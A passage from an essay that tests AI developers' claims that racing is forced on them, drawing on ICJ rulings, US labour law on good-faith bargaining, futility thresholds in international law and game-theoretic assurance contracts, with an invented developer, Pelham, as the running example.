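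Holding AI developers to the same standard is harder to justify, because the states had signed a treaty and developers have signed nothing comparable. The judges also observed that any realistic search for disarmament needs the cooperation of all states, so no state could conclude the negotiations alone. Thirty years later nobody has concluded them, which may be a collective failure but doesn't show which states tried. Anyone judging a single developer's excuse likewise has to look at that developer's conduct.

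### Meaningful talks and mere protest

In the 1960s, West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands were dividing up the seabed of the North Sea. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to use equidistance, which puts every point of a boundary equally far from the nearest points on the two coasts. The German coast curves inwards, so this method would have confined Germany to a triangle between its neighbours. The countries settled partial boundaries in 1964 and 1965 but could not agree on the rest. They then asked the International Court of Justice which rules applied (*North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*, 1969).

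The ICJ (1969) held by eleven votes to six that equidistance was not compulsory and that Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands had to agree on a fair division. It added that they could not just go through a formal process of negotiation. The talks had to be meaningful, which they are not when a party "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it". The talks of 1965 and 1966 had failed this test because Denmark and the Netherlands were convinced that equidistance bound Germany and saw no reason to depart from it.

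The Danish and Dutch governments apparently believed that the law was on their side, and the judges did not accuse them of insincerity, but the talks still fell short. A developer can likewise sincerely think that its own safety policy is the right model for the industry, but it isn't negotiating if that policy is the only document it will discuss.

In *Georgia v Russia*, the ICJ (2011) had to decide whether Georgia had tried to negotiate before suing. Georgia sued Russia on 12 August 2008, during a five-day war, under a treaty against racial discrimination that allowed suits only over disputes "not settled by negotiation". As evidence of negotiation, Georgia cited a press briefing at which President Saakashvili had accused Russian troops of ethnic cleansing, and similar accusations by its representative at the UN Security Council. The court found by ten votes to six that it could not hear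 the case. Negotiation requires at least "a genuine attempt by one of the disputing parties to engage in discussions", and accusations show only that there is a dispute.

The attempt must also address the matter in dispute. Georgia and Russia had negotiated about the status of two breakaway regions and the role of Russian peacekeepers, but the judges held that those talks were irrelevant to a claim about racial discrimination. In June 2008, Saakashvili had written to the Russian president with proposals that covered the return of refugees, and had received a reply. But he did not ask Russia itself to do anything about the refugees, and the judges noted that he approached it as a go-between and possible guarantor.

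Five judges of the ICJ (2011) dissented jointly and called the majority's approach "excessively formalistic". They had a point, since Georgia had three days to negotiate in the middle of a war. A company that has been racing for years has weaker grounds for that objection because it has had much more time. Its chief executive may protest the dangers of the race in published essays, and its staff may meet their rivals every month to compare safety tests, but neither amounts to asking a rival to slow down.

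### Hard bargaining and surface bargaining

American labour law has more detailed tests. Employers and unions must meet at reasonable times and "confer in good faith", but neither has to accept a proposal or make a concession. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces these rules, therefore has to distinguish hard bargaining from surface bargaining. A hard bargainer wants a contract on its own terms, while a surface bargainer only pretends to negotiate, to avoid a contract.

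The NLRB allows a good deal of hard bargaining. In *ACL Corporation d/b/a Atlanta Hilton and Tower* (1984), a hotel had rejected all of a union's proposals "categorically" and asked, at meeting after meeting, for a one-year extension of the old contract. At the last meeting, it offered 20 cents an hour more, starting a year after the old contract had run out. The union's negotiator said he saw no change, and the hotel's spokesman replied, "Well, that fulfills our obligation." An administrative judge found bad faith, but the NLRB's members disagreed. They found that the hotel had attended thirteen sessions and accepted a sick-leave proposal in principle. They also found none of the usual signs of bad faith, such as delaying tactics, sending a negotiator without enough authority or withdrawing terms already agreed.

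George Washington University Hospital attended thirty bargaining sessions with a union. It wanted the power to discipline staff without cause and change their benefits at any time, along with a ban on strikes and an end to binding arbitration. The union accepted 22 of the 26 subsections in the hospital's draft on management's powers, but the hospital responded by restoring nearly all of its original wording. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) found that the main demands together would have left employees worse off than having no contract, and inferred that the hospital was trying to prevent one. The D.C. Circuit upheld that finding in *District Hospital Partners, L.P. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2025). According to Law360's *District Hospital Partners, L.P., et al v. NLRB* (2025), the hospital then asked the full court to reconsider.

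Reasonable people can disagree about such cases. An earlier NLRB panel called the hospital's conduct lawful hard bargaining, though the agency withdrew that decision because one member owned shares in a fund invested in the hospital's parent company. Still, a useful test is whether the other side would be better off with no agreement. Suppose a developer offers to pause after finishing its current training run, provided its rivals stop theirs today. The rivals would be better off with no agreement, so the developer can expect them to refuse.

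The Atlanta case also depended on the difference between "cannot" and "will not". The union had asked to see the hotel's accounts. In an earlier case, *Truitt*, the US Supreme Court had held that an employer who claims it cannot afford a raise may be bargaining in bad faith if it refuses to back up the claim. If the argument is important enough to make, the justices said, "it is important enough to require some sort of proof of its accuracy". The hotel had said only that it would not pay more, so it could keep its accounts closed. A developer that pleads competitive pressure is saying it cannot slow down, so by the same reasoning it should be ready to offer some proof.

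The labour rules are too lenient to borrow in one respect. The NLRB lets a party stand firm merely because it is strong enough to get its way, although the precedents seem to conflict on this, according to a later NLRB text. This rule suits disputes in which the two sides bear most of the consequences of failing to agree. If AI developers fail to agree, the public bears much of the risk, and a developer that held out because it was winning has a weak claim that it was trapped.

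### Seven steps for a developer

Based on these tests, a developer that was really trying to agree on a pause would take the following steps, listed roughly from least to most demanding.

1. It states exactly which rivals must pause, what they must stop and for how long.
2. It puts that proposal to them directly.
3. It answers their proposals.
4. It accepts inspection.
5. It bears some cost before the others do.
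6. It does not work against the agreement elsewhere.
7. It stops when the others meet its condition.

Pelham, an invented company, has three close rivals. Its chief executive tells an interviewer that Pelham would gladly pause "if everyone else did". Nobody can accept that offer, because "everyone else" might include a laboratory that doesn't exist yet, and nobody could show that Pelham had broken its word. After some criticism, Pelham publishes terms. It will not start any training run above a stated size for six months if its three named rivals do the same from 1 March. These terms can be an opening bid, and under the North Sea test Pelham should be willing to change them.

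So far Pelham has only published its offer. Its rivals may suspect that the offer is meant for journalists, and each may wait for another to respond. Pelham therefore writes to all three chief executives, asks them to pause and names a negotiator with authority to agree. Without this step, it would have been in much the same position as Georgia.

One rival, Dunmore, replies by proposing three months instead of six, and a lower limit on the size of training runs. Pelham doesn't respond for ten weeks. It doesn't have to accept Dunmore's terms, but the labour rules require "some reasonable effort in some direction", and silence doesn't meet that requirement. Employers have got into trouble even when they were not completely silent. As the D.C. Circuit (2024) recounted, the NLRB found that the hotel company Troutbrook had broken the law by refusing for months to discuss wages and benefits, although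 it was negotiating a contract. In the NLRB's *Garden Ridge Management, Inc* (2006), an employer gave no reason at the hearing for refusing to meet more often. Its chief negotiator had told the union that he enjoyed taking time off between sessions to contemplate. Pelham ought to explain what is wrong with three months and suggest an alternative.

Dunmore also wants outside inspectors to check every company's computing records. Pelham refuses because the records contain trade secrets. That is a good reason to limit what inspectors see and whom they may tell, but not to refuse inspection altogether, since Pelham would then be asking its rivals to rely on a promise they could not check. An outright refusal suggests that Pelham either expects to cheat or does not expect a deal.

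Pelham might next postpone a training run by three weeks while the talks continue, which would give its rivals some reason to believe the rest of its offer. Neither the ICJ nor the NLRB requires a party to make a concession first, so skipping this step counts least against a developer, unless its lead is long enough to absorb the delay.

Meanwhile, Pelham's lobbyists are trying to defeat a bill that would impose the same six-month limit on all four companies. The NLRB considers a party's conduct "both at and away from the bargaining table", and here the conduct away from it is much more revealing. If Pelham honestly thinks the bill is badly drafted, its lobbyists should be offering amendments.

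On 1 March, all three rivals stop on Pelham's original terms, but Pelham announces that it needs to finish the run it has just begun. The NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* explains that American labour law requires employers to sign a contract they have reached with a union. Pelham is in a similar position, because its rivals have now done everything it asked. Carrying on would also cast doubt on its earlier claim that it kept going only because they refused.

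Some of these steps matter more than others. A developer that leaves out either of the first two has made no attempt that anyone could assess, and one that fails at the last was probably never willing to agree. The middle four are evidence to consider together, as the NLRB does. Leaving out a step is harder to explain when it would have taken little effort or expense.

### Shareholders, secrecy and cheap talk

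Pelham's directors may object that they owe duties to its shareholders and cannot give up the company's position. That objection fails for the first three steps, which take little more than executives' time. For the later ones, the law gives directors more discretion than they sometimes suggest. Many American companies incorporate in Delaware, where judges generally do not second-guess a business decision that informed and disinterested directors made in good faith. Directors could reasonably conclude that a joint pause protects shareholders from a disaster that would ruin the company. But in a 2010 case about the classified-advertising site Craigslist, a Delaware judge held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company may not openly set aside its shareholders' financial interests to serve the public.

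A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's main business have both taken this form. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. They therefore can't say that the law obliges them to put profit first, but it doesn't oblige them to pause either. They have wide discretion over the balance. Only shareholders, generally those with at least 2 per cent of the stock, can sue them over it, so the public, including people whom the company's models endanger, can't enforce the duty.

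The shareholders' losses are commercial, and they don't excuse a developer, just as losing her job wouldn't excuse the courier.

Pelham might instead say that it has been negotiating in private, which could well be true. A chief executive may be willing to discuss a pause in confidence but have to reject it in public, and lawyers worried about competition law may insist on discretion. If the private attempt was genuine, Pelham has its excuse whether or not outsiders know about it. But outsiders have no reason to take its word, just as the judges in *Bailey* did not have to assume that escaped prisoners had tried to surrender. Pelham could say that talks are taking place without revealing the terms, or lodge dated copies of its proposals with an independent lawyer who can later confirm what it offered and when. A company that keeps even the existence of an attempt secret for years, and mentions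 it only when criticised, should expect people not to believe it.

Public offers have the opposite weakness. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if making it requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that intends to keep racing would still like its rivals to pause. It has as much reason to offer a joint pause as an honest developer does, so rivals can't tell from the offer whether the developer is honest. Talk is more useful to people like Whiff and Poof, who both do best by pushing their buttons together and have nothing to gain by misleading each other.

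Making a sacrifice first solves only part of this problem. It deters a company that just wants good publicity, but a cheat might gain so much from its rivals' pause that it would willingly make the sacrifice. Inspection is a stronger deterrent, because a cheat has little to gain if inspectors will catch it and its rivals will then end their pause. A precise offer can also let others test the company that makes it. Pelham's rivals could accept its published terms and everyone could then see whether it stopped, which was not possible with the interview.

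### Building while the talks go on

Suppose Pelham takes the first six steps and the talks drag on. It might argue that it can keep building at full speed in the meantime because its rivals have not agreed to anything, so the pressure that excuses it is as strong as before. If it had to stop to make an offer, every conditional pause would become a unilateral one. It would also have less to bargain with, because it could no longer offer to pause.

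The contrary argument is that building at full speed can wreck the talks. Each larger model gives rivals a reason to catch up before they sign, and it may leave the most dangerous systems outside any later agreement. Something like this happened during the SALT talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1970, the United States began to deploy missiles carrying several warheads that could each hit a different target. The 1972 agreement did not limit those warheads, and the Soviet Union soon deployed its own. American labour law guards against a similar problem by barring employers from making certain changes on their own while they are supposed to be bargaining over them.

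Both arguments have force, but they apply to different kinds of building. Competitive pressure can explain why Pelham keeps pace with its rivals during the talks, but not why it would speed up, or start the kind of training run it is asking them to give up, if it could hold its position without doing so. A company whose lead is too short for it to slow down may have to carry on for a while, but every month of talks adds to the risk it is imposing on the public, so it has a reason to set a deadline and to try another route if the deadline passes.

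## The defence that seeking agreement would be futile

Pelham at least opened talks. A developer that never approached its rivals may say it had no reason to, because they would have refused. This is the futility defence, the claim that a person need not have tried a way out because trying would have failed.

An executive could argue that a slowdown protects the public only if nearly every frontier company joins it, including those in China, and that each company does best if the others slow down and it doesn't. The US government could compel the American companies to join, but it doesn't want to, and no company can force it to. Executives who spend a year on failed proposals also have a year less to make their own models safe. The executive could compare this to the courier's case, since nobody expects her to stop at a police station she knows is empty.

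Much of the executive's defence is accurate. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. But an obstacle can make failure likely without making it certain, and the executive treats several predictions as one even though they need different evidence.

### Five predictions

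The executive first predicts that rivals will refuse. The best evidence for that would be their answer to a specific proposal. Their statements to journalists are weaker evidence, and in September 2026 those statements suggested the opposite. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI both said that AI development needed to slow down. Neither of them accepted any terms by saying so, but a developer can no longer assume that they would refuse to discuss slowing down.

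The prediction about China combines two claims, that it would refuse an agreement and that it would cheat on one. Whether China would refuse depends partly on what is proposed. According to ABC News, Amodei thinks a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons would be the easiest agreement to reach, testing before release harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. Even if China would probably refuse the speed limit, it might accept the ban. Whether China could cheat depends on what inspectors can detect, which is largely a technical question that AI companies are well placed to study.

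A developer would need officials' replies to actual requests, or votes on actual bills, to show that the government will not act. A president's opposition is strong evidence about his term but weaker evidence about Congress or his successor. His opposition doesn't explain why a developer never approached its rivals. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

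The claim that one company speaking up changes nothing is easier to check, because companies have spoken up and others have responded. When Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Hours after Amodei announced a delay in training in November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans, as UA.News reported. They had probably been drafting the proposal already, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to discuss limits than of Anthropic's influence. OpenAI also published figures on how its models' ability to predict text had improved during training and asked other companies to publish theirs, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. It suggested using the figures to help pace development. All these steps involved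 much less sacrifice than a pause would, so they don't show that a rival would follow Anthropic into one.

Finally, the executive says that seeking agreement takes time and loses ground to competitors. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic told investors its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Amodei wrote that by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months. But those losses come from holding a model back, and writing to three chief executives takes only a few days. The objection is also not really a plea of futility, since a hopeless attempt would be pointless even if it took no time and lost no ground.

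Developers can make the defence look stronger than it is by dismissing each route separately. Suppose Pelham has four routes to a slowdown, each with a 5 per cent chance of success. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 19 per cent. They are probably not independent, because the same political mood could block all four, but Pelham would have to argue that rather than reject the routes one by one.

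### Three legal thresholds

International lawyers have had to decide how hopeless a remedy must be before someone may skip it. A foreigner injured by a country must normally try that country's courts, which lawyers call exhausting local remedies, before her own government can bring a claim for her. Article 15 of the International Law Commission's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection makes an exception for remedies that would do her no good, and the commentary discusses three ways to define that exception.

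The strictest threshold is obvious futility, which comes from the Finnish Ships arbitration of 1934. Finnish shipowners sought payment from Britain for ships it had used during the First World War. They lost before a British board and did not appeal. The arbitrator, Algot Bagge, held that an appeal would have been obviously futile, because the appeal court could consider only points of law and none of these could have overturned the board's findings of fact.

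The most lenient threshold excuses the claimant if she had no reasonable prospect of success. The European Commission of Human Rights accepted this threshold in several decisions.

Judge Hersch Lauterpacht proposed a threshold between these, that of no reasonable possibility of effective redress, in the Norwegian Loans case of 1957. France had sued on behalf of French investors who wanted Norway to repay its bonds in gold. A Norwegian statute seemed to block their claim, but Lauterpacht thought they should have tried the Norwegian courts first, because it was not clear enough that those courts could not have helped.

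The International Law Commission considered the first threshold too high and the second too generous. It adopted Lauterpacht's threshold and added that the remedy must be reasonably available. A claimant therefore cannot skip the courts merely because she will probably lose or because appeals are difficult and expensive. She has to show that the legal system is not reasonably capable of helping her, for example because the courts have no jurisdiction, notoriously lack independence, or have consistently decided similar cases against people like her.

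The choice of threshold can determine whether a developer keeps its excuse. The table shows the result for Pelham under each of the three thresholds, where "yes" means the futility defence succeeds.

| Pelham's situation | Obviously futile? | No reasonable possibility of an effective result? | No reasonable prospect of success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rivals say in interviews that they will never pause, but nobody has made them an offer. Pelham puts the chance of agreement at 5 per cent. | No | No | Yes |
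| Its rivals have twice rejected the same written offer this year, and nothing has changed since. | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| The law forbids the companies to agree, and the authorities have refused in writing to make an exception. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first situation, the rivals can stop and the public would be safer if they did, so agreement is a reasonable possibility, though an unlikely one. In the second, the rivals could still change their minds, but their repeated refusals resemble a settled line of court decisions.

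Lauterpacht's threshold also seems the fairest for AI developers, even though the exhaustion rule is demanding for a reason that doesn't apply to them. The rule gives a country the chance to correct its own wrongs before another country intervenes, and no AI company is entitled to similar patience from its rivals. But the person who has to exhaust local remedies is the victim. If lawyers expect her to try an unpromising court, a company that is putting other people at risk can hardly ask for an easier test.

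### What a small chance is worth

One can also ask whether a small chance of agreement is worth what it costs to pursue. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose Pelham's campaign would raise the chance of an effective agreement from 2 per cent to 5 per cent, and an agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The campaign would then lower the overall risk from 9.88 per cent to 9.70 per cent. This reduction of 0.18 percentage points is the 3-point gain in the chance of agreement multiplied by the 6-point reduction in risk that an agreement would bring.

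If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, even this small effect means the campaign saves 1.8 million lives on average. If the campaign costs $200 million, that is about $110 per life. American agencies use a figure of more than $10 million per life when they assess safety rules, so the cost is a poor reason not to try.

Lost safety work is a better reason not to campaign. Suppose the campaign distracts Pelham's senior staff and so raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. The campaign is still worthwhile on the original figures, but modest changes to those figures would make it no longer worthwhile.

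| Assumption | Change in risk from the campaign (points) | Change after counting the distraction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| The chance of agreement rises only from 2% to 2.1% | −0.006 | +0.044 |
| An agreement cuts the risk only from 10% to 9% | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| One failed campaign in ten raises the risk from 10% to 12% | +0.01 | +0.06 |

In the last row, failure does enough harm to reverse the result even without counting the distraction. Because the campaign fails 95 per cent of the time, even a small chance that failure makes matters worse has a large effect on the result. For example, rivals might conclude that Pelham is close to a breakthrough and speed up, or legislators who have voted down one bill might refuse to consider another for years. Failure could also do some good, for instance if the talks leave the companies with contacts they can use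 in an emergency. A developer that says a failed attempt would be dangerous should be able to explain how it would cause harm.

A 3-point gain in the chance of agreement is far too small to count as an escape by itself, but Pelham can pursue it without giving up any of its other work to protect the public. If a safe phone call gave the courier a one-in-thirty chance of getting her brother protected, we would expect her to make it, even if she then had to go on with the delivery.

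### Acts that matter only near a threshold

Whether one company's efforts could raise the chance of agreement is a version of a problem that philosophers have discussed using the example of buying chickens. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a shopper who buys a chicken from a factory farm. Her purchase will probably make no difference, because the butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens only after every 25 sales. But she doesn't know how many people will buy chickens that day, so there is a 1 in 25 chance that the total, including her purchase, is an exact multiple of 25. If it is, not buying would have spared 25 chickens. On average, then, her purchase makes one more chicken suffer. If that suffering outweighs her pleasure in eating the chicken, she should not buy it.

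Kagan thinks all such cases have thresholds, even when each act seems too small to notice. He imagines a thousand people who each control one switch on a torture machine. With no switches on, the victim says he is in no pain. If no single switch made a difference he could feel, he would still say this with all thousand on. But he would then be in agony, so at least one switch must make a difference he can feel.

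Most public statements in support of a slowdown might change nothing, but one might finally persuade a rival's board or a hesitant senator. A developer that doesn't know which statement will persuade someone has a reason to make its own.

Kagan allows an exception that helps the developer. Suppose a reliable group proves to a shopper that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. The butcher will order two crates whether or not she buys a chicken, so she does no harm by buying. If a developer knew how its rivals would act whatever it did, it could likewise say that asking them made no difference. But Kagan sets aside the influence of her purchase on other shoppers, which he says may be decisive. A developer that proposes an agreement is trying to influence the others, so it cannot set that effect aside.

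Budolfson (2018) replies in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that Kagan's averages go wrong when people know something about where the threshold lies. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print 25,000 next month only if he sold more than 18,000. By Kagan's reasoning, each purchase leads to about one extra shirt on average. But a customer who knows the sales figures can be almost certain that this month's total won't land exactly on the threshold, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is practically zero. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers, and that the chance of making a difference depends mainly on how far sales are from the threshold.

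This seems right, so nobody can show by arithmetic alone that a developer's call for agreement matters. If two of Pelham's rivals have privately said they would sign and the third is wavering, Pelham's offer could secure the agreement. If all three have just raised money by promising investors a larger model, another speech from Pelham will probably achieve as little as another T-shirt sale. But Richard's customer is confident because he has seen years of sales figures, and a developer that has never made an offer has no comparable record of how close its rivals are to agreeing.

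The developer is also one of only a handful of companies. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, a 2020 blog post, discusses the philosopher Julia Nefsky's doubts about using expected value when a person has an extremely small chance of making a difference, or can make only a tiny one. In a 2011 reply to Kagan, she also objected to his claim that there is always a threshold. Her doubts are serious for one shopper among millions choosing what to eat, but they matter less for a leading AI company, whose refusal might prevent an agreement by itself.

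### Predictions that cause refusals

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. One of his examples was a solvent bank that fails because its customers hear that it will fail and withdraw their money. Predictions that rivals will refuse to slow down can come true in the same way.

Suppose Pelham and Dunmore would each accept a pause if they thought the other had at least a 40 per cent chance of accepting, but each puts that chance at 30 per cent. Neither makes an offer, and both keep racing. A year later, each points to the other's conduct as proof that it was right. Both were wrong, because each would have accepted if it had thought the other slightly more likely to accept.

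Pelham can learn almost nothing from that year of racing about whether Dunmore is open to a pause. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Pelham initially thinks Dunmore is as likely to be open to a pause as opposed to one. Without an offer, Dunmore would race in either case, so its racing should leave Pelham's estimate at 50 per cent. Now suppose Pelham makes a written offer, which Dunmore would accept 60 per cent of the time if open to a pause and 5 per cent of the time if not. Pelham should lower its estimate to about 30 per cent if Dunmore refuses and raise it to about 92 per cent if Dunmore accepts. Either answer would give Pelham evidence about Dunmore's position. Without making an offer, Pelham has only an untested prediction, which is weak evidence for the futility defence even if its executives repeat it often.

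In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a similar fatalism about AI itself. He thinks it is a mistake to see building AI as rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds. They can also change the odds of an agreement, and a developer that treats those odds as fixed makes much the same mistake.

A company in a true prisoner's dilemma gains by continuing even if it is sure the others will stop, so reassurance does not change its mind. It would need an agreement that changed what it could gain by cheating. A developer that pleads futility should therefore say whether it thinks its rivals distrust the others or simply want to win. If the problem is distrust, an offer may help solve it.

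### Relying on past refusals

A developer doesn't have to keep asking for ever, though. Its best answer is that past refusals and known incentives can be enough to show that a new attempt would be futile. The court in *Lovercamp* accepted a history of futile complaints, and the International Law Commission accepts a consistent line of adverse decisions, even if the claimant hasn't tried the remedy herself. Under the Commission's commentary, a claimant may also sometimes rely on another person's attempt to obtain a remedy, if that person brought essentially the same claim. Likewise, if Dunmore has rejected a careful proposal from one company, Pelham may not need to send it an identical one.

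There is also a moral argument for this defence. The blog post *when is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that if everyone else is certain to bring about a harm whatever you do, it is sensible not to make "delusional attempts" to cooperate, and the fault lies with the others. That seems right when the others really are certain to bring about the harm.

How strongly a past refusal supports this defence depends on what the rival turned down and why. A company that rejected a two-year halt might accept a three-month one, and a company that objected to the lack of inspectors might agree if someone provided them. If the developer never learned why its rival refused, it can usually find out by asking, which takes very little effort.

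Rivals' known incentives are an even less reliable guide to whether they would agree. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings in September 2026, and their profit motive gave reason to expect them to press ahead. But OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News. Delaying a share sale is different from pausing training, which OpenAI might still have refused. Even so, a developer that had relied on its rivals' incentives, or on a refusal from the year before, would have had good reason to ask again.

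## How a willingness to pause can be made binding

Suppose Pelham asks again, and this time Dunmore answers that it would pause if Pelham did. Pelham says the same about Dunmore. Both mean it, and both go on training larger models. Neither has broken its word, because each promised to stop only if the other stopped. Two promises of the form "we will if they will" can be kept whether both companies pause or both race for years.

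### Why willing companies keep racing

The numbers below show how good each outcome is for Pelham. Dunmore's position is the same with the names swapped.

| | Dunmore pauses | Dunmore races |
|---|---|---|
| Pelham pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Pelham races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 3, the companies are in an assurance game. Both would most like to pause together, and each races only because it fears being the only one to stop. If racing alone is worth 5, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each would most like to race while the other stops.

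Let p be the probability that Dunmore pauses. In the assurance game, if Pelham pauses, it gets 4 if Dunmore also pauses and 0 if Dunmore races, which averages 4p. If Pelham races, it gets 3 if Dunmore pauses and 2 if Dunmore also races, which averages 2 + p. Pausing is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be above 2/3. If Pelham thinks Dunmore is 60 per cent likely to pause, it should still race, because racing is worth 2.6 on average and pausing only 2.4. Dunmore may reason the same way, in which case both companies race even though each would rather they both paused and thinks the other probably will.

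In the prisoner's dilemma, racing averages 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p however likely Dunmore is to pause.

### A contract that needs both signatures

Suppose there is a written contract to pause. It takes effect only when both companies have signed, and a court can enforce it.

If Pelham signs and Dunmore doesn't, the contract has no effect and Pelham can do whatever it would have done anyway. If both sign, both pause and Pelham gets 4. Pelham couldn't have done better by refusing. In the assurance game, 4 is the highest payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, Pelham could get 5 only if Dunmore paused alone, and Dunmore's signature doesn't oblige it to pause unless Pelham signs too. Dunmore would race, and Pelham would get 2. So in either game, signing never leaves Pelham worse off than refusing, and it sometimes leaves Pelham much better off.

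A developer can reasonably refuse to pause first for fear of being the only one to stop, but that fear doesn't justify refusing this contract. A developer that would still refuse must doubt that the contract would work, dislike its terms, or expect to do better in a race than in a joint pause. The last reason undermines a duress excuse, because a developer that prefers the race isn't trapped in it.

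The argument assumes enforcement, verification and agreed terms. Enforcement matters because Pelham is still tempted to cheat after signing. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gains 1 by racing in secret while Dunmore pauses. If inspectors would catch it one time in four, the penalty must exceed 4 to deter it. Better verification raises the chance of catching a cheat, so a smaller penalty is enough. It also partly answers Irving's doubt that companies will act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

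The terms of a pause may be the hardest part to settle. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set a limit on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, the usual measure of its size. These limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, so two companies could both be sincerely willing to "pause" but have in mind limits that differ by a factor of a thousand.

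If a careless third company outside the contract overtakes them both, the joint pause is worth less than 4.

### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract extends the idea to any number of parties. Each party pledges to contribute but is bound only if enough others pledge too. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works like this, charging backers only if a project reaches its funding target.

Somebody has to choose how many signatures the pause requires, though. If Pelham and its three rivals need all four, one refusal blocks the pause. If they need only two, a company that would pause with two others may not sign, because it might have to pause with only one.

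*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) describes a mechanism that lets each party choose its own target. Each party says it will contribute if at least a certain number of parties, including itself, contribute. Suppose four companies use this mechanism to arrange a pause. Pelham and Dunmore each say three, another company says two and the last says four. All four can pause, because that meets every company's condition. If the last company refuses, the other three still pause. But if Dunmore then raises its number to four, its condition fails. That leaves too few companies for Pelham, and then too few for the company that said two, so nobody pauses.

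A party can always choose a number that leaves it no worse off than if nobody had contributed. Reischmann and Oechssler proved that if people choose only such numbers and keep adjusting them in their own interest, they can settle only on outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. Their laboratory experiment tested this in two settings. In one, the shared benefit was worth the same to every participant, and everyone knew how much. In the other, it was worth different amounts to different participants, who had incomplete information. In both, every stable outcome fitted the prediction, and people contributed significantly more than under an ordinary voluntary scheme.

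The experiment provides encouraging evidence about willingness but little about cheating, because the mechanism itself turned messages into contributions. An AI company, by contrast, would have to carry out its own pause. Companies also care about who joins, not just how many. Pelham might pause with its two closest rivals but not with two distant ones, so it would need to name the companies rather than specify a number.

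### Treaties that wait for enough members

Governments face the same choice between counting and naming when they decide how many ratifications will bring a treaty into force.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals, but no particular country had to ratify it. It took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed. It also restricted members' trade in the chemicals with countries outside, so staying out became more costly as others joined.

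The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, so each of them has a veto. By the end of 2023, more than 170 countries had ratified it, but nine of the 44 were not among them. The United States and China had signed without ratifying, and Russia had just withdrawn its ratification.

The negotiators of the test ban drew up their list because many of them thought a ban would be worth little if a country able to build nuclear weapons stayed outside it. The ozone treaty could start with fewer members because each tonne of chemicals that a country gave up helped a little, whatever the others did. An AI pause is somewhere in between. If most of the danger comes from a few leading companies pushing one another to go faster, a pause that began with companies controlling, say, 80 per cent of the most advanced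 computing power would do a lot of good. It would do much less if one careless outsider could cause the catastrophe alone. The members could protect themselves with a clause that releases them if an outsider comes within a stated distance of the lead.

The test ban also shows that verification can start before a treaty takes effect. Its members have already built a worldwide network of sensors, which detected North Korea's nuclear tests.

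People have been drafting AI treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already proposed a limit above which states would agree not to develop AI systems. The most detailed text is Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. It would

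- prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations;
- require monitoring of runs above 10²²;
- move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia) into monitored facilities.

The United States and China would form the first executive council and decide by consensus, so the draft has two indispensable members rather than 44. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, and the others may use that time to make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. A company contract would need similar exit terms, since a party that can leave with a finished model on a week's notice has given up very little.

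MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt all this at once. It suggests that the two countries first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits.

### Pledges by researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggested an assurance contract for employees. Each researcher would promise to stop working on more capable models for an agreed number of months if enough colleagues at every leading laboratory did the same. Someone would survey researchers to find numbers they could accept, then set up a website to collect the pledges. Signatories would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the site would publish only a running count for each unnamed company until the condition was met.

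The count could be useful even if it never reached the target. A researcher who thinks she is alone would learn that 125 colleagues feel the same way, and a chief executive who says that nobody in the industry would stop would have to explain the figure.

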